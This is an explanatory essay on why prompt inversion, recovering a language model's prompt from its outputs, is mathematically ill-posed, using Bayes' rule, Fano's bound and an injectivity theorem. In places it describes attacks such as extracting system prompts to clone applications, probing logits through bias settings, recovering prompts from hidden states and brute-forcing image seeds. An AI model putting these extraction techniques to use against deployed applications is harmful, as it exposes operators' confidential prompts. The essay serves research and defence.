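# The ill-posedness of prompt inversion: why an output text does not fix the prompt behind it

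## What prompt inversion is and when an inverse problem is ill-posed

Prompt inversion is the attempt to recover a language model's prompt from its output. Researchers also call it language model inversion or, in *DORY* (2024), prompt recovery. It is harder than generating text from a prompt because different prompts can produce the same output.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give the example of the output "Bogota" and guess that the prompt was a question about the capital of Colombia. That may well be right, but "What is the largest city in Colombia?" has the same answer, and "Reply with the single word Bogota" also produces it. Someone who sees only the output cannot tell which of the three prompts the model received.

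Longer outputs rule out more prompts, though perhaps fewer than one would hope. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, start from a numbered list of advice on learning what competitors charge. Their inverter (a model that generates a prompt for a given output) produced seven candidates. The third is identical to the original prompt: "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?" The seventh is about the tactics a company might use to do this, and the second is about the strengths and weaknesses of the competitors' pricing. A person might plausibly have typed any of these three before getting that list.

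### Tokens, probabilities and how a model picks its words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can take as input and generate, and contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A prompt is the sequence of tokens that comes before the text the model generates.

In many chat products the prompt has two parts. The developer writes a system prompt, with instructions about role, tone and limits, which the application puts before every request without showing it, and the user types the user prompt. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, treat the two as separate targets. The whole input is unknown when the user prompt is the secret, but someone trying to recover a system prompt supplies the user prompt and can send many different questions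 with the same hidden text.

For each position in its output the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula called softmax turns them into next-token probabilities: if token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Bogota", "Lima" and "Quito", with logits 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. The probability that prompt $x$ leads to a whole output $y$ of $m$ tokens is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

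$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

How the software picks each token matters a good deal for inversion. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and in the toy example "Lima" would come up about once in nine draws. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three outputs that Llama-2 Chat gave to one prompt, a multiple-choice question about nonrenewable resources. All three outputs name coal, but in different words.

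### Who inverts prompts, and why

Attempts to invert neural networks go back at least to 1990, according to Suhail and colleagues. In November 2023, Morris and colleagues formulated the problem for language models, defining language model inversion as recovering the prompt from the model's next-token probabilities. They were motivated by the practice of offering models as a service, where customers see the outputs but often not the full prompt. A customer may want to know the prompt, while the company wants to protect it. Zhang and colleagues later studied the version in which the observer has only text. They describe one adversary who reads outputs that other people have published and wants the prompts behind them, and another who queries an application directly to extract its system prompt, perhaps to clone the application.

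*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) lists several other reasons to invert prompts. An auditor may want to know whether any input makes a model produce some harmful text; the paper credits Jones and colleagues (2023) with first proposing this kind of audit for language models. A security team may search for a backdoor trigger, a phrase that someone has trained a model to respond to in a harmful way. A privacy researcher may test whether a chatbot's replies reveal personal details from the user's request. A provider may want to show that its model did not write a published text falsely attributed to it. Researchers also use inversion to interpret a model's outputs, hoping that the recovered prompt helps explain why the model wrote them.

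Another, more modest motive for prompt inversion is reuse. Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, imagine someone who admires a marketing plan, recovers a prompt for it, and runs that prompt with a different product. This person doesn't care what the first author typed, as long as the recovered prompt works.

### Hadamard's three conditions

Prompt inversion is an inverse problem. Siltanen (2014), in *General theory of inverse problems*, describes such problems as ones where we want to know $x$ but can only measure something that depends on it indirectly, through a forward map $F$. In prompt inversion, $x$ is the prompt and $F$ is the model that turned it into the output, which we call the forward model.

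Course notes from Brown University trace the idea of a well-posed problem to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard in 1902. A problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and depends stably on the data. If any of these conditions fails, the problem is ill-posed.

The University of Waterloo's introductory page *Inverse Problems* illustrates two of the ways a problem can be ill-posed with a trip to buy orange juice. If the shop has sold out, no solution exists. If it stocks two brands that taste equally good and cost the same, a solution exists but is not unique.

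The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Ill-posed problems* gives the usual definition of stability: for every $\epsilon > 0$ there must be a $\delta > 0$ such that any two sets of data less than $\delta$ apart have solutions less than $\epsilon$ apart. One of its examples of an unstable problem is finding the slope of a curve that is known only approximately. Adding the ripple $0.01\sin(10{,}000x)$ to the curve changes its height by at most 0.01, too little to see on a graph, but changes its slope by as much as 100.

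Many problems that scientists have good reason to care about are ill-posed, such as inferring what lies underground from the pull of gravity at the surface. Hadamard thought that a mathematical problem with a real physical counterpart had to be well-posed, which made studying ill-posed problems look pointless, but that view did not last. Scientists get answers to ill-posed problems by adding information that the data do not contain, and people who invert prompts can do the same.

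### The conditions applied to prompts

*Existence* means that at least one prompt makes the forward model produce the text. Under greedy decoding there may be no such prompt, because a person may have written or edited the text, or another model may have produced it. A provider facing a false attribution hopes to show that no such prompt exists. Skapars and colleagues express the idea with a mismatch score $\Phi(f(x'), y)$, which compares what the model $f$ does on a candidate prompt $x'$ with the target output $y$. The score must be zero when $x'$ is the original prompt. If even the best possible candidate scores above zero, no prompt leads to $y$ and the attribution is false. However, no search can try every prompt, so a search that finds no match may have missed a prompt that works.

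Under sampling, the existence condition is almost trivial to meet. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, any prompt can produce any text, even if the probability is extremely small. For the problem to be meaningful, it must require a prompt that makes the output reasonably likely, or one that produces something close enough to it, and the second option needs a definition of "close enough."

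The Bogota example fails on *uniqueness*. Skapars and colleagues want their score to be above zero for every prompt other than the original, so that a score of zero identifies the original. Their score lacks this property when only the text of a greedy output is available, because two questions with the same one-word greedy answer both score zero. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts that make a given answer likely and calls that task ill-posed.

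Suhail and colleagues call the relation between prompts and responses "many-to-many" and attribute it to sampling, which seems only half right. Sampling explains why one prompt has many outputs, but not why many prompts share an output. The three Bogota prompts would still share theirs with sampling switched off.

Hadamard's *stability* condition is almost empty for text if read literally, because two different outputs differ by at least one token and one can always choose a $\delta$ smaller than that. It is more useful to ask how far the recovered prompt moves when the output changes a little. The coal example suggests that it can move quite far. The prompt listed three options without letters, but one of the three outputs calls the right answer "(D) Coal". An inverter that took the letter at face value would reconstruct a question with at least four lettered options, while nothing in the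 other two outputs from the same prompt suggests such a question.

Li and Klabjan asked GPT-3.5 to guess a prompt from a single response about start-up ideas. The guess included three industries that appeared in the response but not in the original prompt: customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity. Another response sampled from the same prompt could have mentioned other industries, and the guess would presumably have included those instead.

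### The historical and the functional question

Someone who asks for "the prompt" behind an output may be asking which prompt actually produced it (the historical question) or which prompt would produce it or a similar output (the functional question).

Engineers have long made the same distinction. Teaching material from the University of Pavia on applied electromagnetics separates identification problems, where one has measurements and wants to recover the sources behind them, from design problems, where one wants a given field and looks for sources that would create it. The University of Waterloo page illustrates identification with a knight who finds footprints in a forest and wonders what kind of dragon left them. A solution exists because some dragon left the prints, but several kinds leave similar prints, and a little mud makes them impossible to tell apart. The page's example of a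 design problem is buying orange juice. A solution may not exist, because there may be no juice to buy, but if there are two good brands, the shopper can take either.

Prompt inversion has a single ground truth for the historical question of which prompt somebody typed, but not for the functional question of which prompts would produce the output. In the Bogota example, all three prompts lead to "Bogota", so all three are correct answers to the functional question. Only one of them was actually typed, and a log of the conversation would show which, but the output may not contain enough information to identify it. The log would not change the answer to the functional question, because the two prompts that nobody typed would still work.

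How much non-uniqueness matters therefore depends on whether the inquirer needs the original prompt or any prompt that produces the output. Suhail and colleagues present their method's ability to find many prompts as an advantage for auditors, who need to know the various ways of triggering a harmful response in order to prevent it. Zhang and colleagues call exact recovery "an overkill" for someone who only wants to clone an application. But a researcher testing whether a chatbot's replies expose what a patient said to it has to recover the patient's own words, or at least the facts in them. A different prompt that would have led to the same reply may contain none of those facts, or false ones. If several candidates are consistent with the output, the researcher can honestly report only how probable each one is.

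According to the Waterloo page, problems like the footprint example "almost" violate uniqueness, because different causes usually leave data that are very similar but not identical. In principle, a better measurement could then separate them. But two prompts can produce exactly the same text, and no closer reading of that text will tell them apart.

Published work does not always keep the questions separate. Morris and colleagues distinguish them fairly clearly. They describe model inversion in general as constructing an input that produces a given output, which is the functional question, and then say they aim to recover the specific prompt the model received. Suhail and colleagues promise "near-exact prompt reconstruction" in their title, but their formal definition accepts any prompt whose responses fall within a set tolerance of the observed response.

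Li and Klabjan instead define success as recovering a prompt identical to the original. Their method cannot check for this while it runs because the original is hidden, so it feeds each candidate prompt to the model, measures how many words the new response shares with the responses it started from, and keeps the candidates that score best. It uses similarity between responses as a proxy for whether a candidate is the original prompt. This will lead to the original only if no other prompt reproduces the responses equally well, and another prompt may, because the solution is not unique.

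## How different prompts come to give the same output

The number of prompts that reproduce a response depends on how closely the output must match. In mathematics, the preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that a function maps to it. Under greedy decoding, the preimage of a text is the set of all prompts that produce it word for word, but sampling requires a looser definition.

Suhail and colleagues supply it with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. They write $P_f(\cdot \mid x)$ for the distribution of responses that the model $f$ gives to the prompt $x$, and they count $x$ as part of the preimage of a response $y$ if $\mathcal{S}(P_f(\cdot \mid x), y) \le \varepsilon$. Oddly, they describe $\mathcal{S}$ as a similarity measure. Read literally, the condition would admit the prompts whose responses look least like $y$. They presumably mean a distance $d$, which is small when two things are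 alike:

$$\mathcal{X}_y = \{\, x : d(P_f(\cdot \mid x),\, y) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The simplest distance is one minus the probability of the exact text, $d = 1 - P(y \mid x)$. Suppose a model produces "Bogotá" with probability 0.9 after "What is the capital of Colombia?" and with probability 0.5 after "Name a city in Colombia". A tolerance of 0.2 admits only the question about the capital, while a tolerance of 0.5 admits both. This distance does not work for long outputs, because the probability of a whole page is a product of hundreds of factors below one and is tiny under every prompt. Even the original prompt would fall outside any sensible tolerance. For a page of text, the distance has to compare wording or meaning instead. The choice of measure and tolerance determines how many correct answers the functional question has.

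*Was it Slander?* (2024) accepts any prompt $x'$ that makes the output $y$ at least as probable as the original prompt $x$ does, $P(y \mid x') \ge P(y \mid x)$, so it needs no fixed probability threshold. It treats finding such a prompt as a separate goal from recovering $x$ exactly. The original prompt always passes this test. But only someone who knows the original can compute $P(y \mid x)$, so the test is more useful for grading an inversion method than for recovering an unknown prompt.

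### Counting

Some prompts must share an output because there are more prompts than outputs. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A token chosen at random from this vocabulary carries $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with two equally likely answers. A prompt of ten tokens can therefore carry about 156 bits. If the model replies only "yes" or "no", the reply carries at most one bit.

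There are about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts. When greedy decoding maps each of them to one of two outputs, at least half of the prompts produce the same output, and no inverter can tell from that output alone which of them was used.

The same argument applies to any output shorter than the prompt. If prompts have $n$ tokens and outputs have $m$, an average of $50{,}257^{\,n-m}$ prompts produce each possible output. For three-token prompts and one-token outputs, that is about 2.5 billion. Skapars and colleagues ran a search under roughly these conditions, on a small model with random prompts of up to three tokens. When the search had only one token of output to match, 98.2% of the matching prompts it found were not the original. With 50 tokens of output, every match it found was the original. At that length there are vastly more possible outputs than prompts, so no two prompts have to share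 an output.

Counting possible prompts overstates the problem for prompts that people actually write. Most of the $10^{47}$ strings are gibberish, so a typical ten-token prompt carries far fewer than 156 bits, though some gibberish does steer models. Counting also gives no hint about which prompts share an output, but two more concrete causes do.

### Paraphrases and unused details

Developers want a model to give the same answer to paraphrases, such as "What is the capital of Colombia?" and "Name the capital city of Colombia". Some of the non-uniqueness is therefore a by-product of the model working well.

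A reworded prompt seems to produce much the same content, though not necessarily the same words. Suhail and colleagues fed their recovered prompts back into the forward model, a small chat model from the Qwen family, and compared the new responses with the old ones. Most of the recovered prompts matched the original prompts almost perfectly, while a smaller group did not. The scores for responses were clustered more tightly near the top, which they take as evidence that many prompts lead to one response. The averages support a more modest conclusion, since responses scored somewhat higher than prompts on closeness in meaning (85.5 against 80.7 out of 100) but no higher on exact matching (61.8 against 64.8).

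A prompt may also contain details that the output does not reflect. In one of Suhail and colleagues' examples, the user asked why an effect in options trading occurs and how to exploit it "in creating a simple trading strategy with code". Their inverter recovered a request for a brief explanation of the effect and how to use it in trading, but not the request for code. The paper prints only the opening of the response, which discusses the time value of options and contains no code. If the rest contained none either, nothing in the response indicated that the user wanted any.

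Different system prompts are especially likely to give the same output, because system prompts often contain instructions for situations that may not arise. If a shop's chatbot has a rule about refunds in its system prompt, its replies about opening hours will be the same with or without the rule. Collecting more of those replies won't reveal the rule, so someone trying to recover the system prompt has to ask about a refund.

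Other details of the prompt show up only late in the output. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) gave their inverter the model's next-token probabilities for a growing number of output positions. In one example, the inverter recovered much of the prompt from the first few positions, but it needed more to recover words such as "felt" and "afraid". A truncated output may therefore leave an ambiguity that the next sentence would have resolved.

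Sometimes a model ignores a detail in the prompt that should have affected its output. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, studied models that turn text into three-dimensional shapes and found what they call "sink traps", where very different prompts lead to almost the same shape. For some characters, changing the requested pose from sitting to sprinting made little difference. They compared numerical representations to measure how far apart the prompts for a subject were, and how far apart the resulting shapes were. In the model they studied most closely, prompts about a surgeon were 0.377 apart on average and the shapes only 0.196. For a dancing girl, the prompts were 0.404 apart and the shapes 0.512. Text distances and shape distances are not strictly comparable, but the contrast between the two subjects suggests that the surgeon's pose is weak evidence of the pose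 the user requested.

### Decoding and sampling

Much of what distinguishes one prompt from another is still present inside the model just before it emits a token. The model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, from the prompt, and then computes the logits from the hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states.

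The proof relies on the hidden state being a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, which is a strong form of smoothness. The difference between the hidden states of two different prompts is then also real-analytic, so it is either zero for all parameter settings or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility. If a developer draws the initial parameters at random from a continuous distribution, the two hidden states therefore have zero probability of coinciding. They also prove that training preserves this property. As a check, they ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same hidden state.

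Softmax loses very little of the information in the hidden state. Nazir and colleagues show that the full list of next-token probabilities suffices to reconstruct the hidden state up to a linear transformation, provided that a certain matrix does not lose rank. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that about 4,600 of the 100,277 probabilities would be enough.

Then the software picks a token and discards the probabilities. One token from a vocabulary of 100,277 carries at most 16.6 bits, far less than 4,600 finely graded numbers can carry. Suppose again that the vocabulary holds only "Bogotá", "Lima" and "Quito". One prompt gives them probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and another gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, "Bogotá", in both cases, so an observer who sees only the text can't tell the prompts apart, although the probabilities would distinguish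 them.

Sampling makes the relation between prompts and outputs many-to-many, and it increases the number of prompts that could have produced a given output. Under greedy decoding, a prompt whose most probable answer is "Lima" never produces "Bogotá", so seeing "Bogotá" rules that prompt out. Under sampling, the prompt remains a candidate, but with less weight than one that makes "Bogotá" more probable.

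But an observer who can sample many outputs from the same prompt can recover some of the discarded information. In a hundred samples, "Bogotá" would come up about 84 times with one of the prompts above and about 57 times with the other.

### Unknowns other than the prompt

So far the prompt has been the only unknown, but often there are others. The forward model is then a function $F(x, u)$ of the prompt $x$ and a second unknown, $u$. For text, $u$ might be a system prompt, a document that the application added to the input, or the version of the model. A one-word reply may occur because the user asked for one word, or because the system prompt includes an instruction to be brief.

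In diffusion image generators, the starting noise is a particularly large unknown of this kind. The model starts from an array of random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, so the same prompt with different noise gives a different picture. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) argues that methods which search for the prompt by numerical optimisation are fundamentally limited if they ignore the starting noise.

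Chen and colleagues tested how much the starting noise can contribute. They took 100 randomly chosen images from COCO (photographs with captions) and DiffusionDB (generated images with their prompts). For each image, they ran the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 backwards to estimate a starting noise, then forwards to rebuild the image. They did this once with the true caption and once with an empty prompt.

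The empty prompt gave better copies than the true caption. Peak signal-to-noise ratio measures pixel accuracy in decibels, and higher is better. COCO images scored 15.73 with the true caption and 22.79 with no caption, while DiffusionDB images scored 19.19 and 25.71. A seven-decibel gain cuts the squared error to roughly a fifth. The empty prompt also did better on both collections by a second measure, designed to track how similar two images look to people.

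Much of the gap probably comes from numerical error, which accumulates when a diffusion model is run backwards and can be made worse by the mechanism that strengthens the prompt's influence. The estimated noise may also be quite unlike anything a random number generator would produce. The gap therefore doesn't show that the empty prompt is a likelier origin for these images than their captions. The result is still a problem for the functional question, because if the noise is free to vary, a prompt with no words can rebuild the picture about as well as any other, and a good reconstruction is not evidence that the prompt is right.

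Learning the value of $u$ removes this source of ambiguity. Software usually generates the starting noise from a single number, the seed. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* describes an attack that can try every possible seed, because PyTorch, a widely used programming library, allows only $2^{32}$ of them (about 4.3 billion) when it generates noise on an ordinary processor. The attack could find the seeds of about 95% of images shared on the platform CivitAI, in 140 minutes each, and a search for the prompt could then start from the right noise.

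### The probability of each prompt

The preimage answers the functional question. For the historical question one also needs the probability of each candidate, which Bayes' rule gives:

$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P(y \mid x')\,P(x')}.$$

Here $P(x)$ is the prior, the probability of prompt $x$ before anyone sees the output, and $P(x \mid y)$ is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The forward model gives $P(y \mid x)$ but not the prior, which depends on who writes the prompts. Nando Tezoh and colleagues build their inverter on this formula and say that other methods find nonsensical prompts because they neglect the prior.

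An invented example shows how the rule works. Suppose the output is "Bogotá", and only four prompts could have led to it:

| Prompt | Prior | Probability of "Bogotá" | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Colombia? | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.54 |
| Name the capital city of Colombia | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.32 |
| Name a city in Colombia | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.09 |
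| Largest city in Colombia? | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.84, which is the overall probability of seeing "Bogotá", and dividing each product by 0.84 gives the posterior.

An inverter that has to name one prompt does best by naming the most probable one, "What is the capital of Colombia?", and it will be right 54% of the time. No other inverter can beat this on this output, however large the model behind it or however long its training, unless it has some further information about the prompt. In general the best accuracy on an output $y$ is $\max_x P(x \mid y)$, and the best average accuracy over all outputs is

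$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_x P(x \mid y).$$

If the observer in the example groups every answer other than "Bogotá" together, the best guess for that group is "Name a city in Colombia", which is right 47% of the time. The average accuracy is then 52.5%, compared with 50% for someone who always guesses "What is the capital of Colombia?" without looking at the output.

None of this limits an inverter that only has to find a prompt that reproduces the output. When the output is "Bogotá", an inverter that always proposed "Name the capital city of Colombia" would be wrong about the original prompt 68% of the time, but its prompt would still produce "Bogotá" nine times in ten.

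### Conditional entropy and Fano's bound

Accuracy depends only on the top candidate. Conditional entropy also takes account of how the remaining probability is spread:

$$H(X \mid Y) = -\sum_y P(y) \sum_x P(x \mid y) \log_2 P(x \mid y).$$

The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the prompt $X$ once the output $Y$ is known. It is zero if every output identifies its prompt, and equals the entropy of the prior, $H(X)$, if the output is independent of the prompt. The difference, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, is the information the output provides about the prompt.

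In the example, the prior has an entropy of 1.65 bits, and seeing "Bogotá" reduces this to 1.55. Averaging over all possible answers gives $H(X \mid Y) \approx 1.56$ bits. On average, the output supplies less than a tenth of a bit about the prompt, which is unsurprising because three of the four prompts make "Bogotá" equally likely.

Fano's inequality turns missing bits into a minimum error rate. If an inverter chooses among $N$ possible prompts and is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

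$$H(X \mid Y) \le h(P_e) + P_e \log_2 (N-1),$$

where $h(P_e)$ is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability $P_e$ and is never more than one bit. The right-hand side counts the bits needed to say whether the guess was wrong and, if so, which of the other $N-1$ prompts was correct. For the output "Bogotá", with 1.55 bits missing and $N = 4$, the inequality implies an error rate of at least 37%, or an accuracy of at most 63%. The true limit is 54%, so the bound is correct but a little generous.

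It can be far more generous than that. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) applies the inequality to observers who intercept a model's internal activations while several machines share the work of running it. Assuming that all $N$ prompts are equally likely, it derives

$$1 - P_e \le \frac{I(X;Y) + 1}{\log_2 N}.$$

The formula holds for any kind of observation, including text. For the ten-token prompts and the yes/no answer, it gives a bound of $(1+1)/156$, or about 1.3%. But if all $10^{47}$ prompts are equally likely and the output only divides them into two groups, the best inverter is right about twice in $10^{47}$ attempts. As the information goes to zero, the bound approaches $1/\log_2 N$, while the attacker's success rate approaches $1/N$, the rate of a blind guess. The paper claims that the success rate approaches $1/\log_2 N$.

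One can compute the posterior of each prompt when there are only four, but nobody can list all the prompts that might have produced a real output. Fano's bound is still useful in that case because it requires only an estimate of the missing information.

### What more data can and cannot resolve

Suppose the observer in the Bogotá example can run the hidden prompt again, and every further sample is also "Bogotá". Each one multiplies the weight of "Name a city in Colombia" relative to the other prompts by 5/9, and after five samples in all, that prompt's posterior is below 1%. The other three prompts make "Bogotá" equally likely, so their relative weights do not change. As the number of samples grows, their posteriors approach 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06. In the limit, the highest possible accuracy rises from 54% to only 59%, and 1.22 bits of uncertainty about the prompt remain.

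Under greedy decoding, the observer would learn nothing from the output if "Bogotá" were the most probable answer to all four prompts. Each prompt would produce it every time, so the posterior would equal the prior and accuracy would stay at 50%.

More data can resolve some ambiguity, but never between prompts whose output distributions are identical. The whole distribution has to match, since two prompts that both give "Bogotá" with probability 0.9 might still differ in the remaining tenth. If "Largest city in Colombia?" occasionally led to "Medellín" and the questions about the capital never did, a single "Medellín" would rule out the questions about the capital. The limit of 59% assumes that the observer never gets such a clue.

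Real models may have no exact ties of this sort. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues from hidden states to next-token probabilities, so two different prompts almost surely give different distributions. An observer who could draw unlimited samples from the full distribution and compute the probabilities for every candidate prompt could, in principle, tell any two prompts apart.

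In practice, the difference between two prompts' output probabilities may be too small to matter. If one prompt leads to "Bogotá" with probability 0.900 and another with probability 0.899, and they differ in no other useful way, it takes about a million samples to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error.

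## How far uniqueness depends on what is observed

A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. The theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, by Nikolaou and colleagues, is about a model's hidden states, and an observer may see much less than those. The title sounds like a denial that prompt inversion is ill-posed, but it isn't true of a model's text. If it were, exactly one prompt would produce "Bogotá".

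### The injectivity theorem

The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the architecture of most chat models, in which the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final hidden state at the last token of the prompt $s$, in a model with parameters $\theta$. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, and the functions inside the model are real-analytic. Someone draws the initial parameters at random from a distribution with a density, then trains the model for any finite number $T$ of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

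$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the maximum length.

As the previous section explained, the proof for the initial parameters needs only one parameter setting that gives two prompts different hidden states, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one for each pair of prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, they switch off everything except the embedding of the last token (the list of numbers that represents it) and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ only in earlier tokens, they set one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, to copy the first differing token to the last position. Since there are finitely many prompts, a random initialisation almost surely separates all pairs.

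The probability of a collision stays at zero after every training step. Each gradient step is a real-analytic map from old parameters to new ones, and it is locally invertible except on a set of zero volume. It can stretch or bend a region of parameter space, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

An engineer can still force a collision, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. A more basic limitation is that the theorem is about real numbers, while computers round. The final hidden state of GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, so it holds 12,288 bits if each number is stored in 16 bits. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, and a prompt of 800 random tokens carries about 12,500 bits, so some 800-token prompts must share a stored hidden state. Nearly all prompts of this kind are gibberish, and nobody is likely to come across a pair that collides.

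The collision tests suggest that rounding matters little for ordinary prompts, because the measured gaps between hidden states are large compared with rounding errors. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and compared about 5 billion pairs. They counted two hidden states as colliding if they were less than $10^{-6}$ apart, and found no such pair. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They found no collisions there either, including among over 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B. They also found none after compressing the weights of several models to four or eight bits. These tests cover a negligible share of possible prompts, so the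 argument for uniqueness still rests mainly on the theorem.

### Recovering the prompt from hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues also provide an algorithm, SipIt, which recovers a prompt from the hidden states at every position in one layer. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces it. The second depends on the first two tokens, but SipIt has already recovered the first, so it only has to search for the second. It repeats this for each remaining token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials (20 × 50,257), while there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of that length.

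SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, given to GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying the tokens in random order also worked, but took over an hour. On a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt recovered all 50 test prompts and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average.

The method also finds the right prompt when the hidden states are noisy, as long as the error in each one is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates for that position. With this much access, prompt inversion therefore meets all three of Hadamard's conditions, provided the hidden states came from a prompt.

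But few observers have this access, which requires something like a leaked cache of the model's internal states or a role in running the model. If an observer has only the last hidden state, the theorem still guarantees that a single prompt fits it, but SipIt no longer works because it needs the earlier states to recover the tokens one by one. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

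Nor does the guarantee extend to text, since different hidden states can still lead to the same token.

### Two meanings of "invertible"

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, claims that typical language model architectures are not strictly invertible, where strict invertibility means that every possible output comes from exactly one input. He argues that transformers do not meet this definition because components such as normalisation layers can map different vectors to the same vector. The apparent conflict with the injectivity theorem comes mostly from this difference in definition.

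A model can be injective on actual prompts even if one of its components is not injective. Squaring is not injective on all numbers, since 2 and −2 both give 4, but it is injective on the list 1, 2, 3. Prompts form a finite list too, and they produce only some of the vectors that a normalisation layer could receive. The strict definition of invertibility also requires every possible output vector to come from some input. A finite number of prompts cannot produce every vector, and Nikolaou and colleagues do not claim that they can.

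Badger's second definition, which is close to what the theorem proves, calls a model invertible on a finite set of inputs if it gives each of them a different output. He considers this almost guaranteed for practically all models and datasets in use. The disagreement concerns a third definition, which requires that someone can find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computing. Badger sets the limit at around 24 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI.

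To test this, Badger froze several models and trained a decoder to reproduce the input text from the last token's final hidden state. With a Llama model of about a billion parameters, the decoder recovered 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token texts, 11.2% in 64-token texts and 5.3% in 512-token texts. He concludes that such hidden states contain relatively little information about the input.

If the theorem is right, that conclusion is too strong. In one of Badger's smaller transformers, the decoder got 5.0% of tokens right when the model had been trained to predict text and 4.7% when it was untrained. The theorem also covers untrained models, so the hidden state identified the input in both cases, but the decoder recovered little of it. The same procedure recovered 33.5% of tokens when the frozen model was a transformer trained to store its input, so the decoder can evidently extract information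 stored in a convenient form. Its scores are a lower bound on how much information the hidden state contains and good evidence of how much one can extract in a day of computing.

An inverter can therefore fail because several prompts fit the data, or because only one does and the inverter doesn't find it.

### Next-token probabilities

An observer who sees the full list of next-token probabilities has nearly all the information in the last hidden state. In 2023, Morris and colleagues made the first attempt to recover prompts from such lists. They trained T5, a small text model, to reconstruct the prompt from the 32,000 probabilities that Llama-2 7B assigns to the next token. It recovered 27% of prompts exactly when tested on prompts held out from a collection of 2.33 million instructions. For the chat version of Llama-2 7B, it recovered 23% exactly, while an inverter trained on the chat model's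 text instead of its probabilities recovered none exactly.

Much of the useful information is in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never produce. Morris and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the next-token probabilities before and after. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which gives most weight to likely tokens. When the changed word was far back in the text, the divergence could be almost zero, but many bits in the stored probabilities still differed. Their inverter also did poorly when given only the highest probabilities and needed almost the whole list to do well.

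Some services that return only text reveal these probabilities indirectly. They let customers add a bias to a chosen token's logit to make the model use that token more or less often. Suppose greedy decoding gives "Bogota", whose logit is 3, and the logit of "Lima" is 1. A customer who tries different biases on "Lima" will find that the output changes to "Lima" once the bias exceeds 2, which is the gap between the two logits. Morris and colleagues propose doing this for every token in the vocabulary, which recovers the whole distribution but takes many queries. According to Nazir and colleagues, some services have withdrawn the bias setting, but others still offer it.

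Nazir and colleagues then improved recovery by using the probabilities at several successive output positions. Their method, PILS, compresses the probabilities at each position and passes them all to an inverter. On held-out instructions to Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 24.3% of prompts exactly from one position, 40.5% from 16 and 51.1% from 64. Across their test sets, PILS recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts exactly as the best earlier method.

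Apart from what rounding removes, the list of probabilities at the first position already identifies the prompt, so the lists at the other 63 positions cannot narrow the candidates further. These experiments used greedy decoding, so the later probabilities follow from the same prompt with no further randomness. The extra lists presumably help because they make the same information easier to extract, as chat models often paraphrase parts of the prompt in their answers.

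### Many texts from the same prompt

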